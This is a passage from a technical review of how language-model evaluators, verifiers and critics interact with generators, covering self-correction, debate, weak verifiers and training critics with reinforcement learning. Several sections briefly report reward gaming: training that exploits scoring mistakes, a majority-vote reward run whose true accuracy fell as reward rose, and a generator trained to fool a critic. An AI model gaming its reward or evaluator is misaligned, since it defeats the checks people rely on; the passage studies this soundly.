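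An evaluator can do better on R if it has information that the spread of answers doesn't contain. A debating copy of the generator usually has only its own answer and the others' arguments, while an evaluator may have tests, sources or special training. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions before a small model scores the rest. It also proves that if the generator is right half the time and N is at least two, rejecting more wrong answers always raises best-of-N accuracy. A proof checker is an even stricter filter, since it never accepts an invalid proof.

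A prompted language model has no such source of information, and asking several of them may not help. Iyengar examined eight models judging answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, which passes the test of TPR + TNR > 1. But a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one randomly chosen judge to a majority of nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Adding judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, as it did here.

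On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and with nine calls they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers. The best type of evaluator also depended on the benchmark. Ranking answers by a combined score from many evaluators picked a correct one on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it did so on only about 43% of problems, less than with a single judge call.

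An evaluator also has no earlier answer of its own in the conversation. This could matter a lot, because Qian found that a model's support for its answer jumped once that answer was in the conversation. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognized flawed reasoning by another model 44.1% of the time, but its own flawed reasoning only 17.3% of the time. However, the two sets of mistakes were different, and a model's own mistakes are ones it is prone to make, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from having already given an answer and how much from having the same blind spots when checking as when answering. Using a fresh copy of the generator as the verifier would remove only the first problem.

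### Correcting one's own work without outside feedback

When a model criticises its own draft, the loop has no separate evaluator. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this kind of self-correction depends on outside feedback. They allowed up to two rounds of correction under two conditions. In one, a program with the answer key stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to change its answer.

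| Accuracy, % | First answer | Stopped by the answer key | No outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains in the middle column made self-correction look promising in earlier work, but they depend on knowing the correct answer. They also require little skill. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that picked an untried option each time the loop continued would fix half of its mistakes in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%, which is nearly the whole improvement.

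The prompt is probably part of the reason GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell so far without feedback. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushes it toward another option, since the wrong options often look relevant. They also found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look better than it is. Madaan and colleagues tested self-correction on writing a sentence with many required concepts, but their first prompt left out instructions that appeared in the feedback prompt. When the first prompt included the complete instructions, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

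Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, particularly when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. In the table, SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. BBEH consists of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions. The last two columns cover only multiple-choice questions.

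| Accuracy before → after, % | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

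On SAT, the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. The other results are much less convincing. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about three-quarters of its correct answers with wrong ones and corrected slightly more answers than it lost, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues also compare revision only with a single first answer, so a vote using the same number of model calls might have done as well. The SAT gains are hard to dismiss, but a short program could check those answers perfectly.

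Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared Reflexion with and without outside tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Reflexion raised average accuracy across several models by 7.2 points with tools and lowered it by 11.2 points without them. Other methods improved accuracy without tools, and the largest gain was from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA. But random guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so part of that gain probably came from repairing unreadable answers. DeepSeek-V3, which the paper classes as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks.

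Stronger models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its mistakes on harder school mathematics, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model fixed 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. The DeepSeek figure is based on only about 30 mistakes, so the difference could be chance. All the models did worse when they were told where their error was, which is odd and worth replicating.

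Models seem to be much better at catching mistakes they didn't make. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of Qwen3 4B. The model openly backtracked and recovered from 81.9% of them on MATH-500 problems and 42.7% on GSM8K. But Kang and colleagues had found that reasoning models rarely corrected wrong answers they had reached themselves. A model usually wouldn't have made the planted error itself, so it has a better chance of noticing it.

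### Repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier

As N grows, the success formula approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and no number of samples can take a filter past this limit. Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit for programs, using a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

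For many weaker models, programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Unless the tests improve, these models can't match GPT-4o no matter how many programs they write.

Stroebl and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for a correct program and a penalty for a faulty one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even when computation was free. This is because easy tasks produce an accepted answer quickly, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where accepted programs are more likely to be faulty. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of faulty ones. If the generator is right half the time, 95% of accepted programs are correct, but if it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are. For some models the best number of attempts was much higher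 when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues don't know why.

Tests catch a larger share of a weak model's mistakes than of a strong model's. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of faulty programs by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. But a weak model makes so many more mistakes that they can still form a larger share of the programs that pass. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these rates would make 88% of the weak model's passing programs correct, and 97% of the strong model's. Because the catch rate depends on the generator, a team that switches to a better one needs to measure its verifier again.

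### Direct comparisons with debate

Few experiments appear to compare debate to a separate evaluator on equal budgets. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) lists several equal-budget studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning did at least as well as debate, but neither of those methods uses a separate evaluator.

One of the listed studies, by Huang and colleagues, compared debate with voting. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with debate using nine generated responses and 88.2% with a vote among nine answers. Another, *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with models revising their answers alone. It shows that the debaters' messages helped too little to justify the extra computation, but it does not show that a verifier would have made better use of that computation.

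*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens and found that single agents did better on questions that require several linked facts. Its debate system already included evaluators. Two debaters answered, critics looked for flaws and wrote improved answers, and a judge chose between them. Because the system combined debate with evaluation, the result can't show which of the two was weaker.

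The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Zhao and colleagues, who applied the same final step before and after debate. This step is a vote followed by a judge. The debaters were four slightly altered copies of a small model, and the results are averages over four such teams and five benchmarks:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over the first answers | 76.09% |
| Vote and judge, first answers | 76.45% |
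| Vote and judge, after round 2 | 78.34% |
| Vote and judge, after round 3 | 78.52% |

Debate added about two points over the judge alone, but it used several times as many generations. Each team had only four first answers, so there were few to choose from. A fairer test would use the debate's extra generations to produce more first answers and have a verifier check each one.

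## How large must the generator and the evaluator be?

The sizes needed depend on the evaluator's job. A critic that only comments on a draft can be far smaller than the model that revises it. A verifier that accepts or rejects answers usually needs to be able to solve nearly the same problems itself. An evaluator whose judgements train the generator may need to be at least as large as the generator, though there is much less evidence for this.

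### Changing one model at a time

The most direct evidence on comments comes from Yang, Harris and colleagues' *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026). They divided self-refinement among a generator that writes a draft, a critic that comments on it, and a refiner that uses both to write the final version. They varied the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at the largest size. The Qwen3 models came in six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 models in four, from 1 to 27 billion.

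The five tasks were planning meetings under time constraints, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, making programs run faster without breaking them, and writing a missing sentence in a story. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores as each model's size changed. The story scores are GPT-4 ratings, and the others are in percentage points.

| Range of scores | Generator, Qwen | Generator, Gemma | Critic, Qwen | Critic, Gemma | Refiner, Qwen | Refiner, Gemma |
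|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 16.0 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Summaries | 10.0 | 25.1 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| Programs | 28.0 | 37.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 17.0 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task in both model families. The refiner's size mattered most with Qwen, but with Gemma the generator's size mattered more than the refiner's on three of the five tasks.

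Yang and colleagues also compared a 0.6B critic with no critic. In the no-critic setup, the refiner still revised the draft, but without comments. For each task, the next table gives the average gain across generator sizes and the average gain across refiner sizes.

| Qwen models | Gain from adding a 0.6B critic | Range across critic sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 9.7 and 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Summaries | 4.6 and 5.2 | 8.0 |
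| Logic puzzles | 8.0 and 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Programs | 9.0 and 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Stories | 3.7 and 4.0 | 0.6 |

The smallest critic helped on every task. On programs and stories, having a critic mattered much more than its size. The opposite seems to have been true on summaries, so the conclusion that performance is "highly insensitive" to critic size is too strong for that task.

These gains are measured against revising without comments. Huang and colleagues found that this can be worse than not revising with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so some of the critic's benefit may come from preventing bad revisions. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gains, because a 0.6B model needs only about a fiftieth of the arithmetic per token of a 32B model. If all three models write about the same amount, replacing a 32B critic with a 0.6B one reduces the total arithmetic by about a third.

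### Why better comments added so little

Yang and colleagues considered two explanations. Larger critics might not write much better comments, or the refiner might not use the improvement. They hand-graded samples of 50 comments from the 0.6B and 32B critics on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant imperfect but not misleading. On logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's scored at least 3. When the large critic was misleading, the small one usually was too. The large critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors.

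In one example, a plan schedules Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. Ronald's meeting must last 75 minutes, and Nancy is only available from 11:15. The small critic found only the first problem, while the large critic found both. But extending Ronald's meeting to 10:45 leaves only five minutes to reach Nancy, so a refiner that fixes the first problem probably has to reschedule Nancy too. A capable refiner may then notice when she is available. This could be one reason an incomplete comment is often enough.

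Yang and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly right. Their evidence for the second is indirect, because it rests on the larger critic giving fuller comments while the final scores rose only modestly. Giving the refiner a complete list of errors written by a person would test that explanation better. Even the 32B critic misled the refiner in 30% of the sampled logic puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good critic could add.

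### When the reviser is too small

In 12 of the 30 Qwen combinations that varied the refiner, the final answers scored worse than the first drafts. All 12 had a refiner with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a 0.6B refiner made a 32B generator's draft worse after comments from a 32B critic. In 41 cases, the comments weren't misleading, but the refiner changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply them. In the other nine, the small refiner followed bad advice that a 32B refiner ignored. The small refiner failed in all 50 cases, so they don't show how often a large one would also follow bad advice.

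The experiments allowed only one round of revision and 700 tokens per reply, and they left out the hardest meeting-planning problems and puzzles. More detailed comments might be more useful if the refiner had more rounds or tokens to act on them.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, also found that weak critics could help stronger models. They paired a 1.7B Qwen3 critic with an 8B reviser on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a 3.8B Phi-4 critic with a 14B reviser on GPQA Diamond and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last three columns give the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The "harmful comment" is a single comment that the researchers reused on all the drafts. Where possible, they chose one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

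| Accuracy, % | One answer | One answer, revised with comments | Best of 16, no revision | Best of 16, ordinary comments | Best of 16, harmful comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | not reported |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |

The 1.7B critic, which scored only 40% on AIME by itself, helped a model that was much better at the task. But the gain over a single answer was only two problems out of 60 on AIME and about three questions out of 198 on GPQA. The IFEval gain was much larger, but most of it remained even with a harmful comment, so much of it probably came from rereading the instructions. On GPQA, a harmful comment removed the whole benefit of revision.

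A strong reviser may also be better at using comments. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) found that comments became more useful as the models receiving them improved from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But Llama 3 70B still did worse with comments from one type of trained critic than with no comments.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

If a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the system may return that answer, because there is no reviser to correct it. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

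Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which probably explains why they accept correct answers more readily when a problem is easy. In one case, a 3B model correctly answered 1/3 to a probability puzzle, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

This can make a verifier worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer. If the generator's mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong options, the verifier accepts the half that match its own choice. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 50%, for an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

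Stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to detect. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues used the same problems for all the generators, so the difference doesn't come from the stronger model failing only on harder ones. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong models can build a coherent solution on one early mistake. Some of the strong model's "mistakes" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong.

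The benefit of a stronger verifier depended on how hard the problem was. On moderately hard problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the average of verifiers' true positive and true negative rates levelled off at around 65%. On the easiest problems, models that could all find the solution still differed in how well they spotted subtle mistakes.

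Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B as verifiers that filtered the same mathematics answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems and when the generator was strong, but in those cases neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

### A small generator with a strong verifier

A verifier can bring a weak generator's accuracy close to a stronger one's, because the weak generator's errors are easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues report that on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank by 75.7%, to 2.5 points. Across all the problems in each subject, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator.

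The filtering formula shows why the gap shrinks. Suppose one generator is right 60% of the time and another 70%:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| Verifier equally good on both (TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7) | 81.8% | 87.5% | 5.7 points |
| Stronger generator's errors harder to detect (TPR 0.95, TNR 0.6) | 81.8% | 84.7% | 2.9 points |

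More than half of the reduction occurs because the weaker generator has more errors to remove, and the rest occurs because the verifier is worse at detecting the stronger generator's errors.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check Qwen3 4B's answers to the same 181 problems. The pair was right 95.4% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o alone at 95.2%. GPT-4o used 193 tokens to check a solution, compared with 482 to write one. But Qwen3 4B alone scored 93.8%, so the verifier added only 1.6 points.

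The saving also depends on how many answers GPT-4o checks. The experiment sampled 64 answers per problem, and GPT-4o appears to use 193 tokens to check each one. Checking all 64 would take about 12,400 GPT-4o tokens, far more than solving the problem once. A system that stopped at the first accepted answer would usually need one or two checks, since nearly all the answers are correct. This would save money for someone who runs the small model cheaply and pays by the token for the large one, although GPT-4o also has to read each solution.

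### Weak judges and groups of weak verifiers

Debates show a similar pattern. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) varied the debaters and the judge separately in translation debates, using GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 13B, a weaker open model of the time. The table shows human ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Vicuna judge | GPT-3.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
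| Vicuna debaters | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5 debaters | 3.47 | 3.69 |

Strong debaters with a weak judge scored 3.47, and weak debaters with a strong judge scored 3.25. The stronger judge added 0.05 points with weak debaters but 0.22 with strong ones, perhaps because the strong debaters gave it better translations to choose from. The models are old and the test covered only one task, but the result fits the larger effect of generator size that Yang and colleagues found.

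Several weak verifiers can also work together if the system gives more weight to the more reliable ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 judges and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. For a verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the factor is only 1.2, yet a plain average gives both verifiers the same weight.

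Their method, Weaver, estimates these rates mostly without an answer key. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and let verifier i accept a share a_i of correct answers and b_i of wrong ones. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

P(both accept) = π·a_i·a_j + (1 − π)·b_i·b_j

The program measures how often each pair agrees and searches for the rates that best fit all the pairs. It estimates π from marked answers to about 1% of the questions. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

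| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Vote over 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model, 100 answers | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models, 100 answers | 69.1% |
| Weaver, 100 answers | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weighting explains only part of Weaver's lead. Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher than a plain average of the same verifiers, depending on the benchmark. The assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently is also doubtful, since Iyengar found that language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitting separate weights for each group. Measuring that ratio would normally require an answer key, so if the main results depend on this step, they overstate what the method can do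 on new questions.

Small models benefited as well. With an 8B generator and verifiers of at most 8B, Weaver scored 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a vote. This nearly matched the 71.6% from a vote by the 70B generator. But Weaver takes much more compute than voting because dozens of verifiers have to read every answer.

To reduce that cost, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier with only 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and added only 0.57% to the cost of generating the answers. So a very small verifier can be enough if it is trained on larger ones' scores. But the verifier was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, only about 40 of the benchmark's 198 questions. It also may not transfer to other subjects.

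### Verifiers from another model family

Similar models may also overlook the same mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy would rise if the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Verifiers from another model family helped most, verifiers from the same family helped less, and models checking their own answers helped least.

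Larger verifiers were better at recognizing correct answers, but often no better at rejecting wrong ones. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers generated by themselves or by other models in their family. When the generator came from a different family, verifiers still accepted more wrong answers if its solutions resembled their own.

The effect of model family is hard to separate from that of ability. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from filtering, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, whose errors are also harder to detect, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker. A cleaner test would have equally capable verifiers from different families check the same answers.

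The definition of a family is also loose. Lu and colleagues put the versions of a model from before and after its final training in different families. They also treat their DeepSeek models as a separate family, although these are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at checking answers from other model families, but reduced the gain from checking their own. One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check would have less to add if the first one works. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, though these phrases are only a rough sign of checking.

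The task also matters, since verification helped more on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on questions of fact. A completed Sudoku or a SAT solution is easy to check, but a verifier can check a fact from memory only if it has learned that fact. A small verifier is therefore more promising for logic and mathematics. If two models are about equally capable, using one to check the other is a sensible default, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

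### When the evaluator trains the generator

A small critic that gives useful comments may still train a generator poorly. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a generator to write plausible reasoning for answers whose original reasoning was hidden. A critic learned to distinguish real from generated reasoning, and the generator learned to fool it.

Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts. It still did well on new examples, but it gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. For example, if generated texts used the word "therefore" more often than real ones, a critic could tell them apart by counting the word, and the generator would learn only to avoid it. Wang concluded that the critic must be at least as large as the generator.

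This is one researcher's remark, without model sizes or measurements, so it can't establish a general rule. It also doesn't contradict the results of Yang and colleagues. Wang's critic judged whether reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct. Also, a 32B refiner can compare a small critic's comment with the original problem and ignore bad advice, but a generator in training can't, because training pushes it toward whatever the critic rewards.

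*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its method learns to improve a model's instructions while training a critic alongside it. Replacing the 8B critic with a 3B one lowered average performance by 9.52 points. An 8B critic from another family also did worse than one from the same family, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found for verifiers.

A small critic can help train a larger model if something else checks the results. Jin and colleagues had a weak critic comment on a stronger model's answers, then trained the stronger model to answer as if it had read the comments. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. On IFEval, a 14B model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the accuracy of a 4B model with a 1.7B critic rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

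The filter used known correct answers, so the small critic did not have to judge which answers were right. Some of the gain may come from the filter, since it selected questions that the strong model could answer correctly. Training on the same questions without the comments would show how much the critic contributed.

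## What changes when models are trained for their roles?

Any general model can be prompted to look for flaws in an answer, but it then relies on whatever skill at criticism it already has. Training for the role changes the model's parameters, using examples of good and bad judgements or a score for each judgement. V and colleagues report that prompted judges often do worse than specially trained ones on reasoning benchmarks. But training reinforces whatever earns a high score, which sometimes includes exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

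Trained verifiers predate debate between chatbots. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the GSM8K math problems and a verifier for them. A generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, a program marked them by their final answers, and the verifier was trained to predict the marks. On new problems, the system returned the solution that the verifier scored highest out of 100. With enough training problems, this helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly.

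Many newer systems use reinforcement learning. A model writes several outputs for one input, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, an output with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the mean and standard deviation cover the outputs for that input. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.7 and theirs is about −0.6. Training raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

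### Debaters trained for debate

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training to make three generators and three critics from copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. The generators answer a question independently. Each critic then reads all three answers and writes its own. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters for each agent, 110 million in total.

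A critic's reward is 2 for a correct answer plus a length term between −0.5 and 0.5 that favors short answers. Its advantage is

A_C = 2(R_acc − acc_G) + R_len

where R_acc is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, acc_G is the share of generators that were right, and R_len is the length term. Leaving out length, the advantages are:

| Generators that were right | Critic right | Critic wrong |
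|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0 of 3 | +2 | 0 |

A critic therefore earns the highest reward when it is right and every generator was wrong, and the lowest when it is wrong and every generator was right. But in every row, a right critic's reward is 2 higher than a wrong critic's. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every reward for a question changes how noisy the updates are but not their average. So the formula may have less effect on what critics learn than it appears to.

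The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. DeepScaleR is the same base model after ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger dataset, with no training for debate.

| Accuracy, % | One answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1 | 39.9 |
| MADA-RL | 36.7 | 41.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3 | 44.3 |

Training for debate added 2.0 points to untrained debate (95% interval 1.0 to 3.0). Ordinary training on more data added more than twice as much, but it also updated all the model's parameters. Replacing the special advantage with the standard GRPO advantage lowered the result by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

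Pulici and colleagues didn't test a vote with the same computation, so the gain over voting is unknown. The debate scores are averages over the three critics, without a final vote. A vote over six independent answers from the base model would have taken about as much computation and might have done just as well.

They also report that trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model. But another version of the base model corrected it on 19.3% and still scored slightly below the base model overall, so this measure is a poor guide to accuracy.

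### Training copies apart

Training copies of one model on the same data can make their mistakes overlap even more. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, instead trained each copy on its own past answers:

1. Three copies debate 500 training questions, and the majority answer at the end serves as the label.
2. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match the label.
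3. Each critic trains on its own debates that ended in the label, including some that began with a different answer.
4. The trained generators and critics debate again, which produces data for the next round of training.

The method needs no answer key. The table shows accuracy on 500 of the easier MATH problems after one round of training. The fourth column shows the accuracy when copies of one trained model debate each other.

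| Accuracy, % | Vote over three | Untrained debate | One trained model, debate | Separately trained models, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 4B | 47.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.2 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Separate training beat shared training by 2 to 5 points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all four favor separate training. The vote is again a weak baseline because it used only three answers and no training for the task.

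Variety among the generators alone doesn't explain the gain. Every model scored lower with separately trained generators and no trained critics than with one shared trained model. In MADA-RL, replacing three trained generators and three trained critics with one of each lowered the score by only 0.6 points, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The benefit of variety may appear only after several rounds of training. After five rounds, Phi-3 reached 66.0% and Mistral 28.2%, but a single trained model stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. The separately trained models kept giving varied answers, while the single model's answers became more alike. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that training and running several models takes much more computation.

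Using the majority answer as the training label can reinforce that answer when it is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a training run that rewarded a model for matching the majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to prevent this by also training the model as a verifier that filters out doubtful majority answers.

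### Critics fitted to the model they advise

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained critics for a particular model, which they call the actor, because an accurate comment can still be useless to a model that can't act on it. They worked on creative writing and research reports, where no program can check the answer.

For each draft, the critic writes four comments, and the actor revises the same draft separately for each one. A judge model with 120 billion parameters scores each comment from 1 to 10 based on whether it identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that part of the text improved. Because the draft and the actor are the same each time, differences in score mostly reflect the comments.

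The first test had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts with different comments. The drafts scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark marked out of 100.

| Comment | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, but revise anyway | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comment on another text | +0.55 |
| Prompted 120B critic | +1.49 |
| Trained 8B critic | +2.78 |

This is good evidence that a trained critic's comments on a draft help because of their content, and that training can make up for a large difference in size. It also qualifies the finding that a critic's size matters little, since two critics can differ greatly in usefulness for other reasons.

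The actor then trained to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts, so that it would write better drafts without a critic. When the critic trained for Qwen3-8B guided the revisions, the actor's score rose by 3.63 points. Critics trained for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B produced gains of 2.75 and 2.29 points. Those critics may have done worse because they trained with smaller, weaker actors, rather than because they trained with different ones. Testing a critic trained for an actor larger than Qwen3-8B would help to separate the two explanations.

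Training the critic and the actor in turn for three rounds raised the final score to 76.72, compared with 75.96 when each trained once on the same amount of data. Three students also compared the two versions' answers to 50 prompts without knowing which version wrote which. The majority preferred the alternating version on 36 prompts and the version trained once on 5. Their preferences matter because the other scores come from language models.

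### What a step-by-step verifier can guarantee

Checking each step as the generator writes it can make an unreliable generator much more reliable. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the generator gets each step right half the time. It completes a correct solution with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the generator may try each step up to ten times, the probability rises to (1 − 0.5^10)^10, or about 99%.

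Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove that a verifier can learn to do this from its own mistakes. During training, the generator proposes steps and the verifier accepts or rejects them. An expert then identifies mistakes, and the verifier updates. Afterwards the system either returns a complete solution or says "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ over the training,

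P(wrong solution) ≤ ε_s

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

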